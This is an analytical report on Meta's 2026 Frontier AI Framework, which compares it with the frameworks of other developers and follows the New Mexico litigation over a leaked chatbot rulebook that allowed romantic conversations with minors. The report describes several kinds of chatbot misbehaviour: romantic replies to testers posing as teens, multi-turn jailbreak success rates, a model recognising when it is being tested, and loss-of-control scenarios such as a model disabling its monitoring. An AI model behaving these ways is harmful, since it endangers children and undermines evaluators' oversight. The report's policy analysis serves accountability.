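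| Frontier model | One that exceeds the most advanced models | Mainly one likely to be more capable in a listed risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or one trained with at least 10^26 computing operations |
| Decision-makers | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Public account of intended behaviour | None promised | A model spec, with published tests of adherence |

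Under the new definition of frontier AI, the framework almost certainly covers the model behind the chatbots. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes Muse Spark, the new model for Meta AI, as likely to exceed Meta's existing models in the listed areas. That meets the definition, even if a competitor has a more capable model.

The new standard is also easier to apply to a companion chatbot. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in an outcome, while uniquely enabling an outcome means being the "essential controlling factor". A chatbot is clearly a material factor in its own romantic conversation with a teenager, and it no longer matters whether another model could have written the same lines. However, the standard still applies only to outcomes that Meta has listed.

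The new measures are more permissive at the critical level, because Meta can continue developing a model if it validates safeguards that reduce the risk. The change matters less at the high level, where Meta had always planned to work on reducing the risk. Under the new measures, Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and moderate after them, then released it in Meta AI. Withholding a chatbot from teenagers until its safeguards work would also be sensible, but nothing in the new table requires it.

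A change to a content rule would not prompt a new assessment either. Meta presumes that slight retraining leaves a model's risk level unchanged. The framework requires a new preparedness report, Meta's public account of a model's risks, mainly when Meta releases a new model or one that has become materially more capable in the listed areas.

### Loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. The two outcomes it lists are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. In one scenario, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour afterwards. In another, the model disables its monitoring software.

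None of this requires a criminal or a hostile state, so the framework now covers harm that nobody intended. Meta also began to consider how models tend to behave as well as what they can do. For models that reach certain levels of ability, its example limits include a score of at least 40 per cent on a test of honesty under pressure and at most 50 per cent on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. Under version 1.1, a similar honesty test did not affect Code World Model's rating. Muse Spark scored 89.1 per cent on the first test and 47.7 per cent on the second, only 2.3 points below the limit. Its successor scored 1.1 per cent on the second test, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

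Meta could write a limit on romantic replies to teens in the same form. That limit would not belong under loss of control, though, because a chatbot that follows a permissive rule is under control. In 2025, Meta's own standards allowed the romantic conversations, and Meta retrained the chatbots within weeks of the leak.

Meta did give some attention to slow harms. It wants to study the emerging risk that people will rely on AI until they can no longer supervise it, an erosion it says "can be gradual". A teenager's emotional dependence on an AI companion also builds up gradually, but Meta does not include it among the emerging risks.

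### Harms that Meta handles elsewhere

Below the four criteria for including a risk, Meta added that some catastrophic harms may not meet all of them, for example because they "unfold gradually or [are] partially remediable". It wrote that these harms remain serious and "are addressed through other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework. The passage does not mention children, but it fits the likely harm from a companion chatbot well.

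The 2026 rewrite is clearer about what it excludes than version 1.1, which did not explain why a risk was missing. It also makes the question of whether harm to children is catastrophic less important, because even if it is, Meta could still reply that the harm should be handled outside the framework.

So a lot depends on the other processes, and Meta has published little about them. The framework mentions a mandatory risk review for new launches, periodic internal checks and oversight by the board. The Muse Spark report adds that content safety standards describe what the AI may and must not generate in response to a user, which was also the purpose of the Content Risk Standards. For users under 18, a separate youth taxonomy, which sorts risks into categories, applies in addition to the content safety standards. The report doesn't include the text of the standards or the taxonomy.

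Meta publishes much more about its moderation of people's posts. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* reports that Meta incorrectly removed less than 0.1 per cent of content on Facebook and Instagram, and that the number of false positives more than doubled in late 2025. These figures don't cover teens' private chats with Meta AI, but they show that the company can choose to publish an error rate, even an unflattering one.

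### Child safety in the Muse reports

Meta did test how Muse Spark treats minors. According to the April report, staff sent Meta AI prompts that it had not seen in training, some direct and some ambiguous, and measured the share of answers that broke the rules. Other language models, which Meta had calibrated against human judgements, assessed the answers. Meta compared its youth test results with those of other companies' assistants that have a dedicated version for young people.

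Meta said that Meta AI "met our requirements for launch" in every risk category, but it published neither the requirements nor the scores. It discussed two categories as examples, violent crime and suicide/self-harm, and wrote nothing specific about romantic or sexual conversations with teens. These omissions are hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which Meta promised that the report would detail "all of our evaluation results, including what we tested and what we found".

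Meta was far more open about biology. The BioTIER test measures whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons. The framework's example of a passing result is at least 80 per cent refusals or safe answers normally, and 40 per cent under attack. The report gives Meta AI's result as 98 per cent. Readers can compare that result with the threshold and judge whether the threshold was high enough, which nobody outside Meta can do for the youth tests.

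Meta explains that the industry has no agreed standards for such tests, and that companies' policies and methods differ too much for a fair ranking. That is a good reason not to rank companies, but Meta could still have published its own violation rate. Meta's thresholds also depend partly on how competitors perform, so they could be lenient if competitors perform badly. Readers also learn little from a low violation rate unless they know what the rules are.

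Some of Meta's published results bear indirectly on teens. Like The Wall Street Journal's testers, Meta tested persistence. It used software that adapts its requests over several turns. These attacks succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark without Meta AI's extra filters, and 31.7 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. In July's version of the test, the rate was down to 0.5 per cent for Muse Spark 1.1. These are overall rates for content that Meta disallows, so they can't show how the model responds to a persistent 14-year-old.

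Meta also compared Muse Spark's behaviour with its answers, in separate conversations, about how it should behave. In 19.3 per cent of about 1,200 cases, the model misbehaved in a way those answers did not endorse. The chatbot with John Cena's voice had shown a similar gap in the Journal's tests. None of the five sets of tests Meta used was specifically about minors.

Good results also warrant some caution, because a model that identifies an adult posing as a teenager might behave better than it would with a real teenager. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark identified tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta's private tests are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because the model's output raised the possibility of a test in 2 per cent of samples from internal tests, against 19.8 per cent from public ones. Meta also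 found only limited evidence that such suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

The later reports contain less about children. In June 2026 Meta tested Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer, but ran only the tests most relevant to its stronger reasoning. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 has no chapter on content safety or young users, even though Meta AI switched to that model. Meta may have repeated the youth tests without publishing the results.

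Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced another model in September, and Meta held back the model's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presents the two October models as the company's most capable yet and, in its title, as frontier models. Meta promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner", but by early December it did not appear to have published one for either.

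There was no sign of a newer framework. *Change record* (2026), from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists an edit to Meta's framework page on 9 September, but the edit only replaced news links. Meta has committed to updating the framework at least every twelve months, so the next version is due by April 2027.

### Could an employee report a content rule?

Version 2 makes it clearer who is accountable for decisions about catastrophic risk. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, oversees testing and safeguards and approves deployment. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments. For Muse Spark, they consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. The framework does not make anyone responsible for the rules on how a chatbot talks to teens.

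Meta also said it was developing a protocol that would let employees report non-compliance with the framework confidentially or anonymously. A rule allowing romance with children would not breach the framework, which has no rule on the subject, so an employee who found the leaked passage on eight-year-olds would have trouble using the protocol.

It would also accept reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk". The employee could point out that Meta now accepts that catastrophic harms can be gradual, but whoever handled the report could reply that Meta deals with those harms elsewhere.

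Meta promised to protect employees who in good faith report non-compliance or refuse to do something unlawful. Refusing to apply an unlawful content rule should therefore be protected, but objecting to a lawful one might not be. Meta's existing whistleblower and complaint policy may be broader, though the framework describes it only as "comprehensive". The promise refers to employees, and many of the people who applied the leaked rulebook were contract workers.

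Even a good reporting channel would have helped little in 2024, when safety staff had made their objections known but lacked the authority to delay the product. Under the new protocol, Meta would send every report to the same two officers and its internal governance staff, but making a report would not give the person the power to delay a product.

### The promised model spec

The most promising addition for children is Meta's commitment to publish a model spec for each frontier model. Meta wrote that the spec would describe intended behaviour in different settings, including honesty, "refusal and redirection" and "adherence to standards of reasonable care". Meta would then test how well the model follows the published spec and report the results. A parent could then read a rule about romance with teens and see how often the chatbot broke it.

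In April 2026 Meta was using an "early internal behavior specification" and planned to release a finalised one later, but it set no deadline. In July it was still testing Muse Spark 1.1 against internal principles, and it reported sound reasoning in all but two of 98 deliberately unfamiliar scenarios. It does not appear to have published a specification by early December. Outsiders therefore can't read the principles in full, and they have no public specification to check for rules about minors.

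The reports partly describe those principles. Meta trains its models to put Meta's policies above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users', so a firm rule against romance with minors should override a character's personality. In 84 interviews, Muse Spark 1.1 never claimed to be human, and its private reasoning referred to an internal specification against doing so. Jeff Horwitz had found no restriction on claiming to be human in the leaked rulebook. But the interviews tested the model as an assistant, and a character instructed to play a person may behave differently.

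A published spec might still leave out the rules for teens. Meta said in April that its specification concerned Muse Spark with minimal instructions, "as opposed to the Meta AI production system". The youth rules apply to that production system, so Meta could publish a complete spec for the model and keep those rules confidential. It could instead include them in the spec, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's published spec contains principles for users under 18, including stronger guardrails when a conversation becomes risky.

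Suppose Meta again trained two versions of the same model, one that declines romance with anyone who seems to be a minor and one that follows the leaked rules. Both would now clearly count as frontier models. If they were as capable as Muse Spark, both would be high risk for biology and chemistry before safeguards, and Meta could deploy both once the same safeguards worked. Both would also pass Meta's tests against its youth standards if those standards still contained the leaked rules. If the spec ruled out romance with minors, Meta would have to treat the two versions differently, because it would have to publish the second version's failures. It could still release that version, since a poor score for following the spec does not by itself raise a model's risk level.

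## Should a catastrophic-risk framework cover harm to children?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also leave harm to children out of their catastrophic-risk frameworks. They disagree about manipulation, the category closest to what a companion chatbot might do to a lonely teenager.

### Where other developers put these risks

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. Under its original Preparedness Framework, a model would reach the highest risk level for persuasion if it could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025), so the persuasion category could in principle block a release.

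OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its five criteria for inclusion. Four of them are nearly the same as Meta's, and the fifth is that OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. A footnote credits Meta's framework, then about ten weeks old, as a partial source.

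OpenAI covered manipulation again in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The document's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI set no risk levels for the category and called its approach exploratory. Under the framework, a risk counts as severe if it involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Harm to many teenagers in separate private chats would not easily count as one incident.

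OpenAI's rules for teens are in its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced Under-18 Principles that put teens' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships, which partly addresses emotional dependence. OpenAI also guides its models to take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play and with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. According to the trade publication CDO Magazine, the models are supposed to avoid immersive romantic role-play with teens altogether. *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an August 2026 update that clarified which "relational interactions" are appropriate for teens. OpenAI plans to default to the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age.

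Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the relevant level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with additional severe-scale harm as a likely result. The definition covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", which fits a companion chatbot fairly well. But Google DeepMind classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, so its concern is people using the model to manipulate others.

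Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, and the automation of research. It mentions manipulation only as a tendency that a developer should try to rule out when arguing that its AI will not commit sabotage.

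| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped from the Preparedness Framework; in the Frontier Governance Framework without risk levels | Exploratory level in the Frontier Safety Framework | No threshold of its own |
| Emotional dependence | Partly in the Under-18 Principles; research outside the framework | No level; left to Google's other safety practices | No threshold; left to the Usage Policy and research on societal impacts |
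| Minors | Under-18 Principles in the Model Spec | No level; left to Google's other safety practices | No threshold; left to the Usage Policy and research on societal impacts |

OpenAI's entries may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### Reasons to keep the framework narrow

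Anthropic defends a narrow scope most directly. It wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most "rather than expand it to address every obligation". OpenAI similarly justified its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

This worry is reasonable, because a committee that has to review hundreds of complaints about a chatbot's tone will have less time for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. There is also some evidence that broader frameworks are weaker. In December 2025, METR singled out Cohere and NVIDIA for covering risks specific to particular uses instead of focusing solely on catastrophe. Cohere's list included child sexual exploitation, and NVIDIA's included persuasion and manipulation. METR did not count either company among the nine with capability thresholds, or among the nine with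 conditions for halting deployment. Two companies are a small sample, and they may have had other reasons for leaving these out, but their frameworks show that a company can list a risk without committing to a threshold or a condition for halting deployment.

This worry doesn't fit Meta's case very well, though. The company already had child-safety specialists, and limiting romantic replies to teens would not have taken a biologist away from other work. It would have taken some of senior leaders' time, but by several accounts Zuckerberg was already spending time on companions in 2024, and he reportedly used some of that time to ask for fewer restrictions.

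A more technical argument against covering harm to children is that the harm is hard to measure. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm, and nobody can say how much harm follows from a given number of romantic conversations. But OpenAI's automated tests for biology and hacking also measure proxies, meaning results that stand in for a danger testers can't safely reproduce. Testers can check in minutes whether a chatbot flirts with a supposed 14-year-old, and the result is a fairly direct proxy.

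Google DeepMind (2026) has shown that researchers can measure manipulation itself. In a study it described in March 2026, it recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or one of two groups with it, and then measured changes in attitude and behaviour. In one of the AI groups, the researchers explicitly steered the AI. They looked at propensity as well as effectiveness, and propensity was the problem with Meta's chatbots. It would be wrong to run this experiment on lonely children, but a company can measure a chatbot's propensity to flirt by having adults pose as teens.

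Defenders of narrow frameworks also point out that child safety needs different experts. OpenAI showed an early draft of its teen principles to the American Psychological Association, which would be of little help in assessing risks from pathogens. This is probably their weakest argument, because frameworks already combine biology and computer security, which share hardly any experts.

The best argument against covering harm to children is that the remedy in Meta's framework would be far out of proportion. Under version 1.1, Meta had to stop developing a model that reached the critical level, but it could deal with a flirtatious chatbot by retraining it or keeping it away from teens, as it eventually did.

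A framework can have milder remedies, however. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at its High level, but does not require work on the model to stop. Google DeepMind has added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, with proportionate measures. It also recommended against very costly security for models that reach the manipulation level, partly because the harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself. Meta's criteria would tend to exclude a harm this slow, whereas Google DeepMind included it with a lighter response. A comparable rule at Meta could have kept a chatbot off teens' accounts until it passed a test.

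A company can make firmer promises about children than about catastrophic risk. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest safety recommendations unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would determine the pace of development. That reason hardly applies to children. Meta did not need its competitors' agreement to stop its chatbots from having romantic conversations with minors. Some teenagers would have gone to Replika instead, but many of those who came across a companion in their Instagram inbox would not have looked for another.

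### Reasons to include children

Mowshowitz found OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of the problem, but didn't think that relieved OpenAI of responsibility. His objection was about persuasion in general, and neither Google DeepMind's category nor NVIDIA's covers ordinary conversations between a chatbot and a teenager. Still, the same reasoning applies to those conversations. Parents and schools can teach children to be wary of chatbots, but Meta would still be responsible for what its chatbots say.

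The simplest reason to broaden a framework is that the harm is already happening. Meta's chatbots were holding romantic conversations with testers posing as minors while, by Meta's account, its models could not bring about any of the six listed outcomes. The usual reply is that a company can correct a visible harm as complaints come in, but may get only one chance to prevent a pandemic. That is a good reason to plan ahead for pandemics, but ordinary correction was slow at Meta. It deleted the passages on romance with children nineteen months after its head of child safety policy objected to under-18 romantic characters.

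Scale is a weaker reason to cover harm to children. Meta's apps have about three billion users, so even a rare problem can affect many children. But exposure to a flirtatious chatbot is not the same as grave injury, and nobody has shown that these chatbots have gravely injured thousands of people, the threshold in OpenAI's definition. A company that applied such a definition honestly might well exclude companion chatbots.

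Commercial pressure is a stronger argument for covering harm to children. Anthropic explained that public safety goals help to secure resources for work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This applies to companion chatbots at least as well as to biology, since few customers want help with a pathogen, whereas companionship was the main thing people wanted from Meta's AI characters. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX center wrote that if companies earn more when people spend longer with a companion, they have a dangerous incentive to make it addictive. But companies could resist that pressure just as well with a binding rule in another document.

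A parent who learns that a company's safety framework leaves out harm to children may reasonably wonder what else is missing. But that parent would also have little reason to trust a framework that listed harm to children without setting a threshold for it.

A framework's scope can also influence other companies and governments. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's criteria, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators can therefore more easily leave a category out of those laws if companies have left it out of their frameworks, although they can pass separate laws on children.

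Adding Google DeepMind's manipulation category to version 1.1 would not have helped in Meta's case, because that category is also about someone misusing the model. To catch the romantic replies, Meta would have needed a chapter that assessed how its own product behaved in individual conversations. Little else in the framework works that way, so the chapter would effectively have been a separate policy.

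### A separate policy with equal force

OpenAI comes closest to the third option, a separate public policy on young people. Its public policy agenda lists frontier safety and youth safety under separate headings (OpenAI, 2026). It also publishes teen safety policies for other developers to use and has a youth safety blueprint for Europe.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework deals with dangerous capabilities and the Model Spec with how models should behave. The Under-18 Principles add to the hard rules, which users and developers cannot override. OpenAI argues that publishing the spec helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Until Meta's rulebook leaked, nobody outside the company could tell whether its chatbots were meant to flirt.

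The principles have less force than the framework, though. If an OpenAI model reaches the High level in biology, the company promises not to release it until the safeguards are good enough. It has not published a failure rate on the teen principles that would also block a release. OpenAI tests its models against the spec, publishes their compliance by section, and acknowledges that they do not yet follow it fully. It can still release them, which is reasonable for a rule about writing style but harder to defend for a rule about sexual role-play with a 13-year-old.

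To give its rules on minors the same force as its Frontier AI Framework, Meta would have to publish a limit on romantic replies to teens and test against it before a new model or content rule reaches their accounts. Someone outside the product group would need the power to withhold the chatbot from teens if it failed the test. Meta has already shown that withholding access is practical by suspending teens' use of AI characters worldwide without withdrawing the underlying model.

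One objection is that a company might treat a separate child-safety policy as less important than its catastrophic-risk framework. That could easily happen, and the frameworks themselves have become less strict. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. It now describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with mitigations". A child-safety policy that was only as strict as the company's current framework would therefore be weaker in 2026 than in 2025, unless the company held it to the older standard.

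Outsiders would also need a way to check the policy. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A policy on children would have the same weakness if only the company that wrote it judged whether it had complied.

Thongbue Wongbandue was 76, and Mahari worried that policymakers would concentrate on age limits and leave adults with little protection. He suggested watching for signs of unhealthy use, such as the amount of time a person spends with a companion. A policy on relationships with chatbots could cover users of all ages and set stricter limits for minors. For example, it could prohibit romance with teens and also prohibit chatbots from telling users of any age that they are real people who can be met at a given address.

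### The Safety by Design commitments

Developers have already tried addressing child safety in a separate policy. In April 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies signed the Safety by Design commitments, which the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised to stop generative AI from adding to child sexual abuse. The companies promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, stress-test their models to see whether they could produce it, and release models only after evaluating them for child safety.

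Meta signed a separate policy on child safety about a month after one of its employees wrote that the leaders of its generative AI group had refused to give parents an off switch. AI Studio opened to the American public three months after the signing. The policy therefore came at the right time, if a separate policy could be enough.

Meta seems to have done at least some of what it promised. The Llama 4 model card, published a year later, describes filtered training data and child-safety testing by experts. Yet the rulebook still permitted romantic conversation with children sixteen months after Meta signed.

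The commitments mainly addressed abuse material and the people who might use AI to make it. A chatbot that tells a high-school student it loves them produces no such material. The commitments also set no failure rate and gave nobody outside the companies the power to hold back a product.

The child-safety commitments were not written to address chatbots' romantic conversations with children, so it would be unfair to call them a failure for missing this. Competitors probably found it easier to agree because the target was narrow and almost nobody defends abuse material. But the result shows the risk of handling child safety in a separate policy, since a company can sign one, carry out much of it, and still have a chatbot that has romantic conversations with children.

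### Would a threshold have helped the staff who objected?

In early 2024, Meta's safety staff could only try to persuade the people who ran the product. A published limit would have let them point out that the chatbot did not meet the company's own standard, rather than argue that romance with teenagers was unwise. An executive who wanted to launch anyway would have had to break a public promise or change it.

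Anthropic believes that its policy has worked this way, and calls the resulting pressure a "forcing function". OpenAI's recent experience suggests the same. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for hacking, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. Staff would probably have had trouble getting approval for anything so expensive if their concern had not been on the list.

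The limit's usefulness would have depended heavily on who wrote it. Zuckerberg reportedly thought companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teens. If Meta had published that as its threshold, safety staff could have cited it against the explicit role-play that the Journal later found on 13-year-olds' accounts. But they might have found it harder to object to romance, because the product group could have replied that the limit allowed a chatbot to declare its love if it didn't describe sex.

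Staff don't have the final say, even when a threshold is well written. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees those decisions.

Staff have fewer ways to raise concerns that fall outside the listed categories. OpenAI's employees can report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of its test results. Anthropic promises to investigate reports that it has not complied with its policy, protect the people who make them, and update its board every quarter. None of this helps a child-safety specialist who objects to a chatbot's tone, because the tone does not violate these policies. No scheduled test requires anyone to consider the specialist's evidence either, so the specialist first has to find a manager willing to listen.

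Some of the companies' other promises are broader. Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and it does not limit this promise to catastrophic risk. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. A similar right at Meta might have let an employee challenge the passage on eight-year-olds before it leaked. These promises protect people who speak up but don't let them delay a launch.

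Working on a listed risk doesn't guarantee influence either. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, a company can keep a risk threshold while disbanding the team that applies it.

A written threshold would therefore have helped Meta's safety staff most if they had helped write it and had the authority to hold back the chatbot until it complied. Even without that authority, a threshold that covered romantic conversations would have made their objection harder to ignore.

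### How much would a clean test prove?

In this invented example, Meta adopts a limit on romantic replies to teens and tests its chatbot in 3,000 simulated conversations, with adults posing as teenagers. The chatbot gives no romantic replies.

If the chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, and conversations are independent, the chance of 3,000 in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher. After 3,000 clean conversations, Meta could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

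That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of users. If teens have 5 million conversations a day with the chatbot, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 5,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out anything up to about 5,000. Larger tests narrow the range:

| Clean conversations in the test | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Failures still possible per day |
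|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50 |

Meta could run a larger test than the smallest of these. Its contractors used more than 45,000 prompts in one round of testing on rival chatbots. If the same number of simulated conversations with its own chatbot produced no failures, the upper limit would be about 330 failures a day.

A threshold of "no failures in testing" means little unless the company also says how many conversations it tested. A useful threshold would state the highest acceptable failure rate and how confident the company must be that the chatbot is below it. Someone would then have to decide how many romantic replies to teenagers are tolerable each day, and that number would be uncomfortable to publish. The company might accept a few mildly affectionate replies but set a much lower limit for sexual ones. It would also need a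 rule for tests that find some failures, since a single failure in 3,000 conversations would raise the possible daily total to about 7,900.

The choice of test conversations matters as much as the number. Suppose only 1 per cent of teens' conversations invite romance. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of these, and even if the chatbot declined in all 30, its failure rate when a teen invites romance could still be almost 10 per cent. If testers instead invited romance in all 3,000 conversations and the chatbot always declined, the rate would be below 0.1 per cent. At 50,000 such conversations a day, there would be at most about 50 failures, as long as the chatbot did not start romances on its own. A threshold should therefore apply separately to the riskiest kinds of conversation, including long ones in which a tester returns to a scene after a refusal.

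Simulated teens may also behave differently from real ones, so a company would need to keep checking after release. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release for most risks of manipulation. Monitoring teens' chats intrudes on their privacy, but automated checks that report only totals would intrude less. If a company decides that even 50 romantic replies a day are too many, it may have to remove the feature for teens, as Meta did with AI characters.

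All of these figures depend on the graders recognising failures. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 replies resembled the romantic answer to a high-school student in the leaked rulebook. A grader who followed the rulebook would have passed all 300. Meta could then have reported no failures and a rate below 0.1 per cent, even though one conversation in ten was romantic. With 300,000 conversations, it would have reported a rate below 0.001 per cent when the true rate was still one in ten. An outside child-safety specialist who graded a few dozen of the same replies without the rulebook would probably have noticed the problem the same day.

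## What do courts, regulators and new laws require?

In August 2026, almost a year after the rulebook leaked, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic conversations with minors. The order applies only in that state, and Meta said it would appeal. Most officials who reacted to the leak in 2025 could only ask questions or issue warnings. The AI laws that California and New York enacted that year would have had little effect on the leaked passages.

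### Letters and information orders

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry on 15 August 2025, the day after the leak. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, reports that he asked for earlier drafts of the rules, internal risk reports on minors and on in-person meetings, and Meta's communications with regulators, all by 19 September. Meta faced no legal penalty for an incomplete answer because Hawley made the request by letter rather than subpoena. He held a hearing that September at which parents described what chatbots had done to their children, and in October he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors. However, New Mexico's lawsuit, rather than the Senate inquiry, revealed Meta's internal messages about companions.

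On 27 September 2023, Senator Edward Markey warned Zuckerberg that Meta was "rushing out a product prematurely" and asked the company to keep minors away from its chatbots. He also asked whether Meta had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users. Meta replied that October, but Markey says it ignored the question about research. In September 2025 he repeated the request and asked for a copy of the Content Risk Standards.

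Markey asked whether the staff who try to provoke bad answers from the chatbots had access to the rulebook. The answer would show whether Meta's testing was independent of its rules. Meta's suspension of AI characters for teens in January 2026 met part of his main request, but the company was under so many other pressures by then that it is hard to attribute much of the decision to his letters.

On 25 August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. They cited the leaked rules and warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would answer for it. They did not ask for documents. They also argued that conduct that would be unlawful or even criminal for a person is not excusable because a machine does it. This was how they intended to use existing law, but no court had yet tested that argument on a flirtatious chatbot.

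On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including both Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they developed and approved characters, tested for harm before and after release, enforced age limits and made money from engagement. The others were Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions for a study of their industry without accusing them of breaking the law.

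If the FTC had asked Meta earlier how it approves characters, the answer could well have revealed the Content Risk Standards to the agency. But the public would not necessarily have seen that answer. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024.

### New Mexico's two claims

New Mexico could go further because it was already suing Meta. In 2023 the state's investigators created a profile of a 13-year-old girl, and adults seeking to exploit a child quickly began contacting it, according to *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026). Using this and other evidence, the state accused Meta of misleading young people about the risks of its platforms, under the Unfair Practices Act, a state consumer protection law. It also claimed that the platforms were a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means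 an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public.

Both claims were designed to avoid Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains in a briefing that the state deliberately sued Meta over its own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, not as a publisher.

A jury heard the first claim between 2 February and 24 March 2026. To count violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used one if it had. They decided on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

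That verdict was about what Meta disclosed. It did not establish that romantic conversations between a chatbot and a child are unlawful, and the $375 million was not a penalty for the leaked rules. But the legal theory could apply to such rules, because a company that tells parents its product is safe for teenagers while privately approving romantic replies to them has withheld something many parents would want to know.

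Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May. On 6 August he ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. Of that, $420 million is for treating young people and $90 million is for screening and assessment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but the judge limited it to five years and reduced the sum because other social media companies had contributed to the harm.

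Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million unless it wins on appeal. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the company's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the total is less than six days' profit. The ordered changes may matter more to Meta than the money. They include a limit of 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, and a ban on most notifications to them at night and during school hours.

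### Were chatbots part of the case?

Chatbots were a small part of the case, which was about social media. Most of the evidence concerned recommendations, notifications and adults who contact children. The ruling's only finding of fact about chatbots rests on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that another expert witness, Damon McCoy, cited internal Meta tests in which the company's chatbots broke content policies up to 67 per cent of the time.

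The 67 per cent figure shows that Meta had measured its own chatbots' failures. But "up to" means it was the worst result, not the average, so it isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary teenager would get a bad answer.

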